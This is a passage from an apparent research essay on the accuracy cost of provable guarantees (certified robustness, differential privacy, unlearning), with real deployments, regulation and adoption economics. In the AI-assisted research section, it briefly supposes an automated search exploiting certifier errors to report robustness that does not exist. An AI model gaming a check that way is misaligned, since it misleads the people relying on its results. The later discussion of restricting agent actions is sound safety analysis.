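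They also proved that with just three points, no ReLU network of any depth allows interval proofs for every region right up to the boundaries between the classes. This does not rule out high certified accuracy at smaller radii. Earlier work had shown that suitable networks can approximate any continuous function while keeping their interval bounds nearly exact. But such networks may be very large or hard to find by training.

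More precise methods use sloping lines as well as fixed limits to bound the possible values inside a network. Those that treat each ReLU unit separately have a similar weakness. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), such methods cannot give exact bounds for any finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers.

Analysing a layer's units together helps, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that the resulting bounds can still be inexact. In their example, a layer can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never the point halfway between them, (1, 1). The method fills in the space between possible outputs, so it has to include (1, 1). The next layers would turn that point into a result of 0, although the network's true minimum is 1. In other networks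 the error can be arbitrarily large.

The same paper gives two ways round this barrier. A developer can add units that leave the network's answers unchanged but make the bounds exact, or split the inputs into smaller regions and analyse each one. Both take more computation, so computing time becomes the limit instead.

Randomized smoothing has difficulty with small changes to every pixel. Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved in 2020 that for many common kinds of noise, the largest l-infinity radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. For a 224-by-224 colour image, √d is 388, so an l2 certificate needs a radius of about 12.2 to cover a change of 8/255 to every value. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies got the same label, the noise would need a standard deviation (σ) of about 3.2, which would leave very little of the picture visible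 because pixel values run from 0 to 1. Gaussian smoothing does not have this problem with l2 changes, and networks built for the l-infinity measure do not need noise.

### Private learning gets cheaper with more data

Differential privacy limits accuracy whatever the training method, but the limit loosens as the data grows. The clearest result is for convex problems, such as logistic regression. For n records, p weights and a privacy budget of ε, the error above that of the best possible model is, in the hardest cases, of the order of

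1/√n + √p/(εn).

The first term comes from the finite sample and applies to ordinary training too. The second is the error added by privacy. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved a lower bound of that size in 2014, and Bassily and other colleagues showed in 2019 that private training can achieve the combined rate. The formula leaves out constants and a factor that depends on δ.

For a model with 10,000 weights, ε = 1 and 10,000 training records, the sampling and privacy terms are both 0.01, so privacy doubles the error. With a million records, the sampling term is 0.001 and the privacy term is 0.0001, so privacy adds only 10% to the error. The two terms are equal when n = p/ε², where n is the number of records and p is the number of weights. With more records than that, privacy adds less error than sampling does.

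The formula applies directly when a developer freezes a public network and privately trains a final linear layer. It does not cover training a whole deep network, whose loss function is not convex, but McKenna and colleagues' predictions for language models show the same pattern, with a much smaller loss when more people contribute text. A hospital studying a disease with only a few hundred patients cannot reduce the loss by adding more people's data.

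### Rare cases

A large dataset can still contain many things only once. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that the most accurate model then has to memorise some individual examples.

Suppose that 20,000 of 100,000 training photographs each show a species that appears in no other photograph. Each of these species might make up only about one in 100,000 future photographs, but together they would make up about a fifth. A model that ignores these examples because any one of them could be a fluke will get most of that fifth wrong. Since there is no way to tell in advance which examples will be useful, the model does best by learning them all.

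Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any single example. If a model trained without the only photograph of a certain beetle would name the species correctly 0.1% of the time by luck, adding the photograph can raise this to at most 0.27% at ε = 1, ignoring δ. This limit follows from the definition, so no training method with that guarantee can exceed it. At ε = 8, the definition allows up to 99.97%, so the poor results of private models on rare cases at ε = 8 must have other causes, such as the noise in DP-SGD.

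The argument applies when nothing else in the training data helps with the beetle. If public data contains other pictures of it, a pretrained model may already recognise it, and the single private photograph no longer matters. Collecting more private data also makes some rare cases common, but it usually adds new rare cases too, so this part of the penalty may shrink slowly.

### A lower limit on the noise in DP-SGD

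Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, derived a limit for the standard private training method. They consider one pass through shuffled data in M steps, so each record appears in exactly one batch. Their attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the data. The quantity κ measures how far the attacker can beat guessing: the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to 1 − √2·κ for the best attack, and to 1 for guessing. The theorem states that either

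σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or κ ≥ (1/√8)(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

The attacker in the proof sees every noisy update and knows the total contribution of all the other records. Subtracting that total leaves M readings of noise, one of which also contains the record's gradient. The attacker looks at the largest reading. The largest of M pure-noise readings is typically up to √(2 ln M) standard deviations above zero, while the record adds 1/σ standard deviations to its own reading. If σ is below the threshold, the record's reading stands out from the noise.

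For CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, M is 390 and the threshold is about 0.29. With less noise than that, an attacker who starts out 50% sure can be right at least 72% of the time. The proof also assumes that the record's gradient is at least as long as the clipping limit. For Poisson sampling, which picks records independently at each step, the limit on κ is about 37% lower.

This restriction is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since private models already use more noise than the theorem requires. The threshold σ is about 0.37 for Sander and colleagues' ImageNet model, which used 2.5, and about 0.22 for VaultGemma, which used 0.614. Meeting the threshold also does not make a model private. On CIFAR-10, a σ of 0.29 gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 103.7 after ten.

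Ertan and van Dijk also measured the loss of accuracy at the threshold. After ten passes with batches of 128, noise and clipping lowered a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.1% to 40.4%. With batches of 512, it fell only from 70.5% to 59.8%, although σ was slightly higher. They had chosen most training settings for ordinary training, so neither result is an upper limit. In 2022, De and colleagues had reached 81.4% under the far stricter guarantee of ε = 8, with settings chosen for private training.

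The theorem covers some newer ways of forming batches, as long as each record lands in exactly one random step. It does not cover private methods that work differently, such as PATE's noisy voting, or attackers who see only the finished model. For some convex problems, proofs that assume this weaker attacker already give a smaller ε for the same noise. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumed attacker, not to DP-SGD itself.

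### How many records can a model forget?

Certified unlearning has no comparable limit on accuracy, because retraining without the deleted records always gives an exact guarantee. The only unavoidable loss is what those records contributed. If a user deletes the only photograph of a beetle in the training data, no method can remove its influence and keep what the model learned from it alone.

How many records a developer can delete without retraining is an open question. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) defines a model's deletion capacity as the number of records a developer can delete before the model's expected error rises more than a small fixed amount above the best possible. For convex problems with a fixed ε and δ, differential privacy alone gives a capacity of about n/√p. The paper's method adds a correction, similar to a Newton step, and reaches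 at least about n/p^(1/4).

With a million records and 10,000 weights, these formulas give about 10,000 and 100,000 deletions, ignoring constants. The method stores a summary of the training data instead of the data itself. A developer who keeps the data can delete any number of records by retraining, so the bound limits how much computation and storage unlearning can save. Deep networks do not meet its assumptions.

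### Why scale alone is not enough

The theory leaves a lot of room for improvement in certified robustness, but simply enlarging today's networks would use that room very slowly. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters, its certified accuracy on ImageNet at r = 1 rose from 21.1% to 22.4%. Reaching 60% at 1.3 points per doubling would take

(60 − 22.4) / 1.3 ≈ 29 further doublings.

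The resulting network would have about 10^18 parameters, half a billion times as many as the larger LipNeXt. If training time grew in proportion, one pass through ImageNet on the same eight-chip machine would take about 18,000 years. Even growing the larger LipNeXt to 100 billion weights, Bubeck and Sellke's highest estimate, would take fewer than six doublings and raise certified accuracy only to about 30%.

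Two results cannot establish a trend, so this calculation is not a forecast. Sampling error alone puts the gain per doubling between about 0.8 and 1.8 points, which corresponds to between 47 and 21 doublings. Differences between training runs could matter more, since two LipNeXt networks of the same depth and width differ by an unexplained 2.1 points. The gain per doubling could also change with size. Both networks in the calculation learned from the same photographs, so it leaves out any benefit from giving a larger network more data.

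A change of method can also make such a calculation irrelevant. In 2022, smoothing with a pretrained denoiser reached 54.3% at this radius, a result that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from repeated doublings of the 2019 network.

### Where past gains came from

The table uses results for Lipschitz networks to roughly divide the progress since 2021 into steps. It shows how many points of certified accuracy each step added between the Cayley network and the largest LipNeXt trained on synthetic images.

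| | CIFAR-10, r = 36/255 | CIFAR-10, r = 108/255 | CIFAR-100, r = 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley to BRONet: better method, three times the size | 9.2 | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| Synthetic training images for BRONet | 7.7 | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| BRONet to LipNeXt: new design, four times the size | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| LipNeXt from 256 million to 512 million parameters | 2.5 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Total | 20.3 | 23.7 | 26.0 |

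Extra data accounts for between a third and a half of each total. Only the last step isolates the effect of network size, and it contributed between 4% and 15%. The shares depend partly on the order of the steps, because a larger network may gain more from extra images than a smaller one.

For proofs against small changes to every pixel, better training of plain IBP explains most of the small gain at 8/255. At 2/255, better IBP training contributed only 6 of the 15.1 points gained, and newer methods contributed the other 9. In smoothing, about two-thirds of the gain on CIFAR-10 at r = 1 came from adversarial training without extra data. The large rise on ImageNet in 2022 had too many simultaneous causes to separate their contributions.

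Gains in private training are easier to trace, because De and colleagues added their techniques one at a time. Together, the techniques raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 28.9 points at ε = 8. Only 3.7 of those points came from larger batches, which mainly require more computation, and the other 25.2 came from changes of method.

Public data had an even larger effect at strict privacy budgets. Pretraining on ImageNet raised test accuracy by 15 points at ε = 8 and by 38 points at ε = 1. On ImageNet, most of the improvement from De's result to Sander's came from choosing better settings, which is closer to tuning than to developing a new method.

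It is unclear how many points of accuracy better privacy accounting has added since 2016, because researchers also improved their training methods over the same years. For certified unlearning, the guarantees differ too much between studies to separate the gains by cause.

### What AI-assisted research could change

Much of the past progress came from ideas, careful tuning and better use of data, and AI systems that can write code, run experiments and prove theorems could speed up all three. They could do little to speed up progress that depended on larger models, which require more chips. An AI research assistant could search for network designs that are easy to certify, tighten a privacy accountant or look for more informative synthetic images. Certified accuracy is a clear target for such a search because a program can compute it without human judgement.

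The target is only as reliable as the proof behind it. An automated search could exploit an error in a certifier, such as the rounding errors that Murray found, and report robustness that does not exist. Computer-checked proofs that also cover the arithmetic would reduce this risk. Slow verification and slow private training would also limit how quickly an assistant could test new ideas.

Mathematical progress can make the known limits stricter as well as provide ways around them. Peter's bound for one broad family of data originally contained a factor that weakened it slightly as the dimension grew. A 2026 proof of the KLS conjecture, a long-standing problem about high-dimensional geometry, removed that factor.

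No research assistant could make a classifier give two answers to the same picture, or let a model trained at ε = 1 learn to recognize a beetle from one private photograph when no other data helps. An assistant could propose a weaker definition of privacy that allows the latter, but the photographer would have less protection. Computation also cannot replace patient data that nobody has collected. Synthetic scans can help a model make better use of existing records, but they cannot show how a disease looks in people no hospital has examined.

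## What would make developers accept the cost?

A smaller accuracy penalty makes a guarantee easier to adopt, but developers still need a reason to want one. The best-documented deployments all use differential privacy. Two of them, at Google and the US Census Bureau, show what leads an organisation to accept lower accuracy and what can make it stop accepting it.

### Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, predicts the next word as people type. It predicts better after learning from real messages, but those messages contain names, addresses and secrets. Google therefore uses federated learning, in which each phone calculates an update to the model from its owner's typing and sends only the update to a server. To make this differentially private, the system clips each phone's update and adds noise to the total.

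Xu and Zhang reported in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) that Google had launched more than 30 of these models in over 15 countries, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. The guarantee covers everything one user contributes, so it is broader than VaultGemma's, which covers single sequences.

The strictest budgets required very many users. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that every batch is a random sample, which is impractical with phones that are often offline or in use. Xu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, used DP-FTRL, an algorithm that doesn't need uniform sampling, and limited how often each phone could take part. For Brazilian Portuguese, an improved version reached ε = 0.994. More than 12,000 phones contributed to each of 2,000 rounds, and no phone could contribute more than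 twice, so training needed at least 12 million phones. In Spain, which has fewer users, the improved algorithm lowered ε from 5.37 to 3.42.

Google compared the models by measuring how people used the keyboard. The private models did either about as well as earlier neural models without differential privacy, or significantly better than the simpler models they replaced. Xu and Zhang give no figure for the accuracy penalty, and the earlier models may have been weaker for other reasons. The tests suggest that users lost little in the switch, but they don't rule out some loss of accuracy from privacy.

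*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025 every Gboard language model trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee, and that adapting small models to the way people type improved key measures by 3% to 13%. Google had trained on users' typing before it had formal guarantees, so it did not strictly need the guarantees to use that data. It adopted them to stop models memorising what individuals had typed, then required them for every new launch.

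Google also offers its tools to other companies. eWeek's *Google Unveils JAX-Privacy 1.0 for Private AI Training* (2025) covers the release of a production version of JAX-Privacy, the library used to train VaultGemma. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, June 2026) presents the library as a way for businesses to fine-tune language models on their own data without exposing that data to extraction attacks. A free library lowers development costs, but its release doesn't show that many businesses use it.

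### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau has to publish detailed population counts and, by law, keep each person's answers confidential. In 2010 it protected people by swapping the records of similar households. Its own tests later showed that someone could re-identify more than 52 million people by linking census records to commercial data (Georgetown University Center for Children and Families, *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*, 2026). The Bureau switched to differential privacy for 2020. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that it did so because differential privacy kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack.

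In April 2021, the U.S. Census Bureau released test data with a privacy budget of ε = 12.2. After users asked for more accuracy, it set the final budget at 19.61, according to the Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021). The increase raised the maximum factor by which one record can change a result's probability from about 200,000 to about 330 million. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) concludes that at such a high ε, the protection people actually received is "harder to know".

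Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, measured the method's loss of accuracy on 2010 data. The method adds noise to the counts, then adjusts them so that none is negative and the totals for small areas add up to those for larger ones. The adjustment reduced the average error in a census block's population from 39.1 people to 4.9. That is still large for a single block, since the median block has only 23 residents. But the census already makes errors of similar size by missing some people and counting others wrongly. The Bureau estimates that these errors average 5.5 people per block.

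The new method was about as accurate as swapping for racial and ethnic groups. It was less accurate for total population, because swapping had left every area's total unchanged. The adjustment also repeats some of its errors from run to run. In two independent runs, the errors in the voting-age populations of towns and cities had a correlation of 0.63. Kenny and colleagues square this figure and conclude that about 40% of the variance is systematic. But if the errors in both runs are equally large, the systematic share is the correlation itself, or 63%.

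*The use of differential privacy for census data*, an earlier study by the same group (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021), examined the effect on redistricting, the redrawing of electoral districts. Kenny told Harvard Magazine that the team found a "shocking bias" against more diverse areas. In 2023 the average biases were small, and the researchers thought the larger privacy budget or changes in the algorithm might be the reason. A larger privacy budget weakens the guarantee, so some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from weaker privacy protection.

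In June 2026, the Bureau's parent department, the Department of Commerce, banned the method. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids adding noise to any statistics from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The two agencies must instead publish less detailed figures or, as a last resort, withhold them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) cites concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) reports that officials also considered the techniques too hard to explain.

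The alternatives also have drawbacks. In Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census*, the economist Lars Vilhuber recalls that his team simulated withholding sensitive figures instead of adding noise when they designed a set of local workforce statistics. Only about 10% of the data would have remained. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blames the ban for indefinitely delaying the 2025 results of a major annual survey.

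Some of the opposition to differential privacy had little to do with the size of the errors. One lawsuit claimed that the method had shifted seats in Congress between states, although the Bureau had not applied it to the state totals that determine those seats. A court dismissed the suit in July 2026, and the plaintiffs turned to the Supreme Court. The Center for Renewing America, a conservative think tank, objected that noise would make it impossible to work out individuals' citizenship status. Better accuracy would not answer that objection, because the guarantee is meant to prevent people from learning about individuals.

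The noise caused errors that data users could see in their own tables, but the people it protected had no way to notice when an attack failed. A developer who sells a guarantee has the same problem.

### What the law requires

The law gives developers several reasons to protect personal data and make models robust, but none of the main rules in the EU or the US requires a mathematical proof.

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw their consent. Whether this right extends to a trained model depends partly on whether the model contains personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, said in *Opinion 28/2024* that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal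 data from it, directly or through queries, is "insignificant". Regulators decide this case by case.

IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* explains that the developer has to supply the evidence. Differential privacy can be part of it, and Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* lists it among the measures in the opinion. But the test does not set a value of ε, and results from simulated attacks can also count as evidence. A proof might not be enough either, since VaultGemma has a strict guarantee for each sequence but can still reproduce text that appears in many sequences.

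US regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete whole models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete algorithms it had developed using its users' photos. The FTC made a similar demand of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. These orders increase the penalty for using data improperly, which could encourage developers to train models in a way that makes it easier to remove data later. But the companies had to delete the models themselves, so proving that a model had forgotten certain records would not have been enough.

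In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidelines for evaluating differential privacy claims. NIST advises evaluators to check more than ε, including whether the guarantee covers a person or a single record, whom users have to trust, and whether the software contains errors. The guidelines could help buyers tell a strong guarantee from a weak one, but they are voluntary.

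The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring robustness. Its Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must also take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article does not specify a radius or require a certificate, so an empirical defence could be enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

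Article 15 could even discourage certification. Developers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions, so buyers would see that a certified model has lower clean accuracy, but not necessarily that a competing model has no certificates.

These duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. Once the EU publishes the standards, regulators will presume that a system that meets them complies with the Act. A standard that included certified accuracy would therefore give developers a strong reason to report it, even if the Act itself still did not require a proof.

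### When adoption pays

For a company that wants to make money, adopting a guarantee makes sense if

S + D + L > V + K.

The left side is what the company gains. S is the extra profit from buyers who want the guarantee, D is the value of the data the guarantee makes available, and L is the liability it avoids, such as fines and lawsuits. On the right, V is the value of the lost accuracy, and K is the cost of the extra computation, work and delay.

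Suppose a company sells software for reading medical scans. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth £1 million a year. A guarantee would bring in £5 million a year and add £1 million in costs, but the proof works only for an older type of network. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Older design with the guarantee | 84% | 88% |
| Older design without it | 90% | 91% |
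| Best ordinary design | 90% | 94% |
| Accuracy penalty | 6 points | 3 points |
| Accuracy given up by adopting | 6 points | 6 points |

In year 1, adoption would cost £7 million and bring in £5 million, so the company declines. By year 3, the accuracy penalty relative to the older design without the guarantee has halved. If that design were the only alternative, adoption would now cost £4 million and pay for itself. But the company could instead switch to the better design its rivals now use. Compared with that design, adopting the guarantee would still mean giving up 6 points of accuracy, so it would still cost £7 million and the company declines again. A buyer who counts mistakes would find the guaranteed model even less attractive than before, because it made 1.6 times as many errors as the best ordinary model in year 1 and makes twice as many in year 3.

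This problem is smaller for guarantees that work with any network. With randomized smoothing, for example, a developer can switch to a better classifier and keep the same proof, although better classifiers have helped less at large radii.

Buyers also have to believe the guarantee. Suppose the total cost does fall to £4 million, and the whole £5 million would come from hospitals willing to pay extra for a private model. If the hospitals cannot check such claims and think only 40% of them are true, they might offer £2 million. An honest company would then lose £2 million by adopting the guarantee, while a dishonest one could make the same claim and keep the £2 million. As honest companies left the market, hospitals would have even less reason to trust the rest. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American term for a bad used car. Removing the accuracy penalty would not solve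 the problem, because the remaining £1 million of added costs would leave an honest company with £1 million, half as much as a dishonest one.

Robustness certificates are the easiest to check, because a buyer who has the network can run the proof again. Nobody can confirm a privacy budget from the finished model, because attacks give only a lower bound on the real ε. Deletion has the same problem, so a buyer needs evidence of how the developer produced the model. For privacy, that evidence could come from an independent audit or from secure hardware that records which program ran. Xu and Zhang see such hardware as a route to larger models with verifiable privacy, but either an audit or the hardware would add to K.

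Google could adopt differential privacy for Gboard without selling the guarantee to users, because it had its own reasons to avoid memorising their messages. It still published its algorithms and privacy calculations, so outsiders could check the method, though not every training run.

The condition also leaves out harm that the developer does not pay for. If a misread road sign causes £20 million of damage and the developer has to pay only £2 million, L includes only the £2 million, so a guarantee can lose money for the developer even when it is worthwhile for society.

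### A tax that changes with capability

The right side of the condition will not stay the same as AI improves. A safety tax function describes how much spending on safety a technology needs at each level of capability. If C is the total spent on making it capable, and S(C) is the total safety spending needed at that point, the tax rate is

S(C) / C.

For some problems, the rate falls to almost nothing once somebody finds a solution. Error-correcting codes, for example, let engineers send data reliably over noisy lines at little extra cost. In computer security, the spending has to continue because each new system can be attacked in new ways. Many technologies probably fall between the two, with a period of heavy spending followed by a smaller permanent cost.

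The highest tax rate can matter more than the final one. Suppose a technology needs £5 million of safety spending when developers have spent £100 million on capability, £300 million when they have spent £1 billion, and £500 million when they have spent £10 billion. The rate rises from 5% to 30%, then falls back to 5%. Developers who are willing to pay 10% would be safe at the start and at the end but not in the middle. They would have to coordinate, slow down or find cheaper safeguards to get through that period.

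Nobody knows the shape of this curve for AI, and "safe" is a matter of degree. A lower tolerance for risk gives a higher curve. The calculation also combines one-time research costs with costs that recur every time developers train or run a model.

A valid robustness certificate covers every attack within its radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, so more skilful attackers do not make it obsolete. It therefore offers a lasting solution to part of an otherwise endless contest between attackers and defenders. But developers must repeat the work of proving guarantees for each new model, and more capable systems need guarantees about more kinds of behaviour. For example, a certificate for small changes to pixels does not help when the same system starts to read instructions or operate a computer.

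### Paying only for the riskiest tasks

Developers could spend much less if only the most dangerous tasks needed expensive safeguards. If a share s of tasks costs m times as much as before, and all tasks originally cost the same, the total rises by

s(m − 1).

If 1% of tasks cost ten times as much, the total cost rises by 9%. If one task in a thousand costs a hundred times as much, it rises by 9.9%. Competition might keep developers from adopting a safeguard that made every task ten times as expensive, but they could probably absorb a 9% increase.

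The calculation works only if developers can identify the risky tasks before running them. Suppose 10,000 of a million tasks are risky, and a filter decides which tasks get the safeguard, at ten times the cost. The filters in the table are invented.

| Risky tasks caught | Harmless tasks flagged | Rise in total cost | Risky tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 9% | 0 |
| 90% | 2% | 26% | 1,000 |
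| 99% | 10% | 98% | 100 |

The most cautious of the imperfect filters nearly doubles the total cost and still misses 100 risky tasks. Protecting everything would add far more, 900%, but the filter may not be good enough if a single failure could be catastrophic.

Real tasks could be harder to sort by risk. An attacker would try to make a dangerous request look routine, so the filter would have to be robust. Several harmless-looking tasks can also add up to a dangerous one, as when someone splits a cyberattack into small programming jobs. And the riskiest tasks may be unusually long. If they make up 1% of tasks but use 10% of the computation, making each of them use ten times as much raises the total by 90%.

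A more reliable approach is to control what the system can do, so that nobody has to predict which requests are dangerous. Companies protect their bank accounts this way, by giving a few people access and making everyone else submit a request. A developer could similarly let an AI agent draft payments freely but send every transfer through a slow, well-tested system. This works well when the AI can cause harm only through a few known actions, such as moving money or changing the software that runs a power station. It works less well when the output itself is dangerous, as with harmful advice.

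Some provable guarantees make it easier than others for developers to confine the accuracy loss to the cases that need protection. For robustness, a system can certify just the images on which an important decision depends. For privacy, developers can add noise only when fine-tuning on a sensitive dataset, and pretrain on public data without it. But they must add this protection during training and cannot wait until a risky question arrives. For deletion, they can put the records people are most likely to withdraw into separate shards, if they can guess which records those are.

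### Research, regulation or selective use

Research can reduce the accuracy lost to guarantees without requiring a sacrifice from any developer, including those who do not care about safety. Once somebody publishes a better method, everyone can use it. In Spain, Google obtained a stricter privacy budget for Gboard by changing the algorithm, without involving more phones in each round. But research that improves guaranteed models does not stop ordinary models from improving faster, and it does little for buyers who cannot check what they are buying. A developer with no reason to want a guarantee will still leave it out unless the accuracy loss disappears completely.

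Regulation can give developers a reason to accept lower accuracy. If every company must meet the same standard, none loses customers to a less careful rival, and suppliers have a reason to invest in better methods and audits. Regulation can also make developers take account of harm to people who are not their customers. This is the strongest argument for a mandate, because research and voluntary adoption do little to address that problem.

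The difficulty is deciding what to require. A rule that set ε or a certified radius too loosely would give false reassurance, and one that set it too strictly could make useful products worse. A single privacy budget for everyone would also favour large companies. Google can reach ε = 1 with 12 million phones, but a hospital with a few hundred patients cannot dilute the noise in the same way. Private training can also reduce accuracy most for small groups, so a privacy mandate could conflict with a duty to treat people equally. The delays to the AI Act show how hard it is to write standards even for an "appropriate" level of robustness. One political decision can also reverse another, as happened at the Census Bureau.

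Developers can also limit guarantees to cases where they open up data or markets that would otherwise be closed. In those cases, the alternative to a guarantee is no access, rather than an unrestricted model. In Mokhtari and colleagues' tests on retinal photographs, without medical training, the public model CLIP did little better than chance. Private training on its features at ε = 8 added about 22 points of AUC, only one point less than ordinary training did. If a hospital will share its images only under a privacy guarantee, the developer gains those 22 points by accepting it, rather than losing one, and so can have reason to adopt the guarantee without any new law.

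But this incentive exists only if developers can't get the data without a proof. Hospitals can also share records under contracts or with patients' consent, or let researchers work inside a secure facility. If those routes are cheaper, the guarantee adds less value. Public and synthetic data can also reduce its value. When Google pretrained Gboard's model on phone conversations generated by a language model, its next-word accuracy was 22.8% higher in relative terms than after pretraining on web text. Xu and Zhang say that private training on real typing still brought significant improvements, so synthetic data did not replace real data in this case. Access may also be worth little if the resulting model is not good enough. In the retinal tests, the private model still fell far short of the best ordinary one, and a clinic might reject it for that reason.

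The evidence best supports the prediction that developers will adopt guarantees voluntarily only for some uses, particularly privacy, where access to data can be worth more than the lost accuracy. Voluntary adoption is less likely for the safety of systems such as driverless cars. A robustness certificate does not give a carmaker any new data, and the people it protects include pedestrians, who have no say in which software the carmaker buys. A rule or the threat of liability would have to provide most of the incentive for carmakers.
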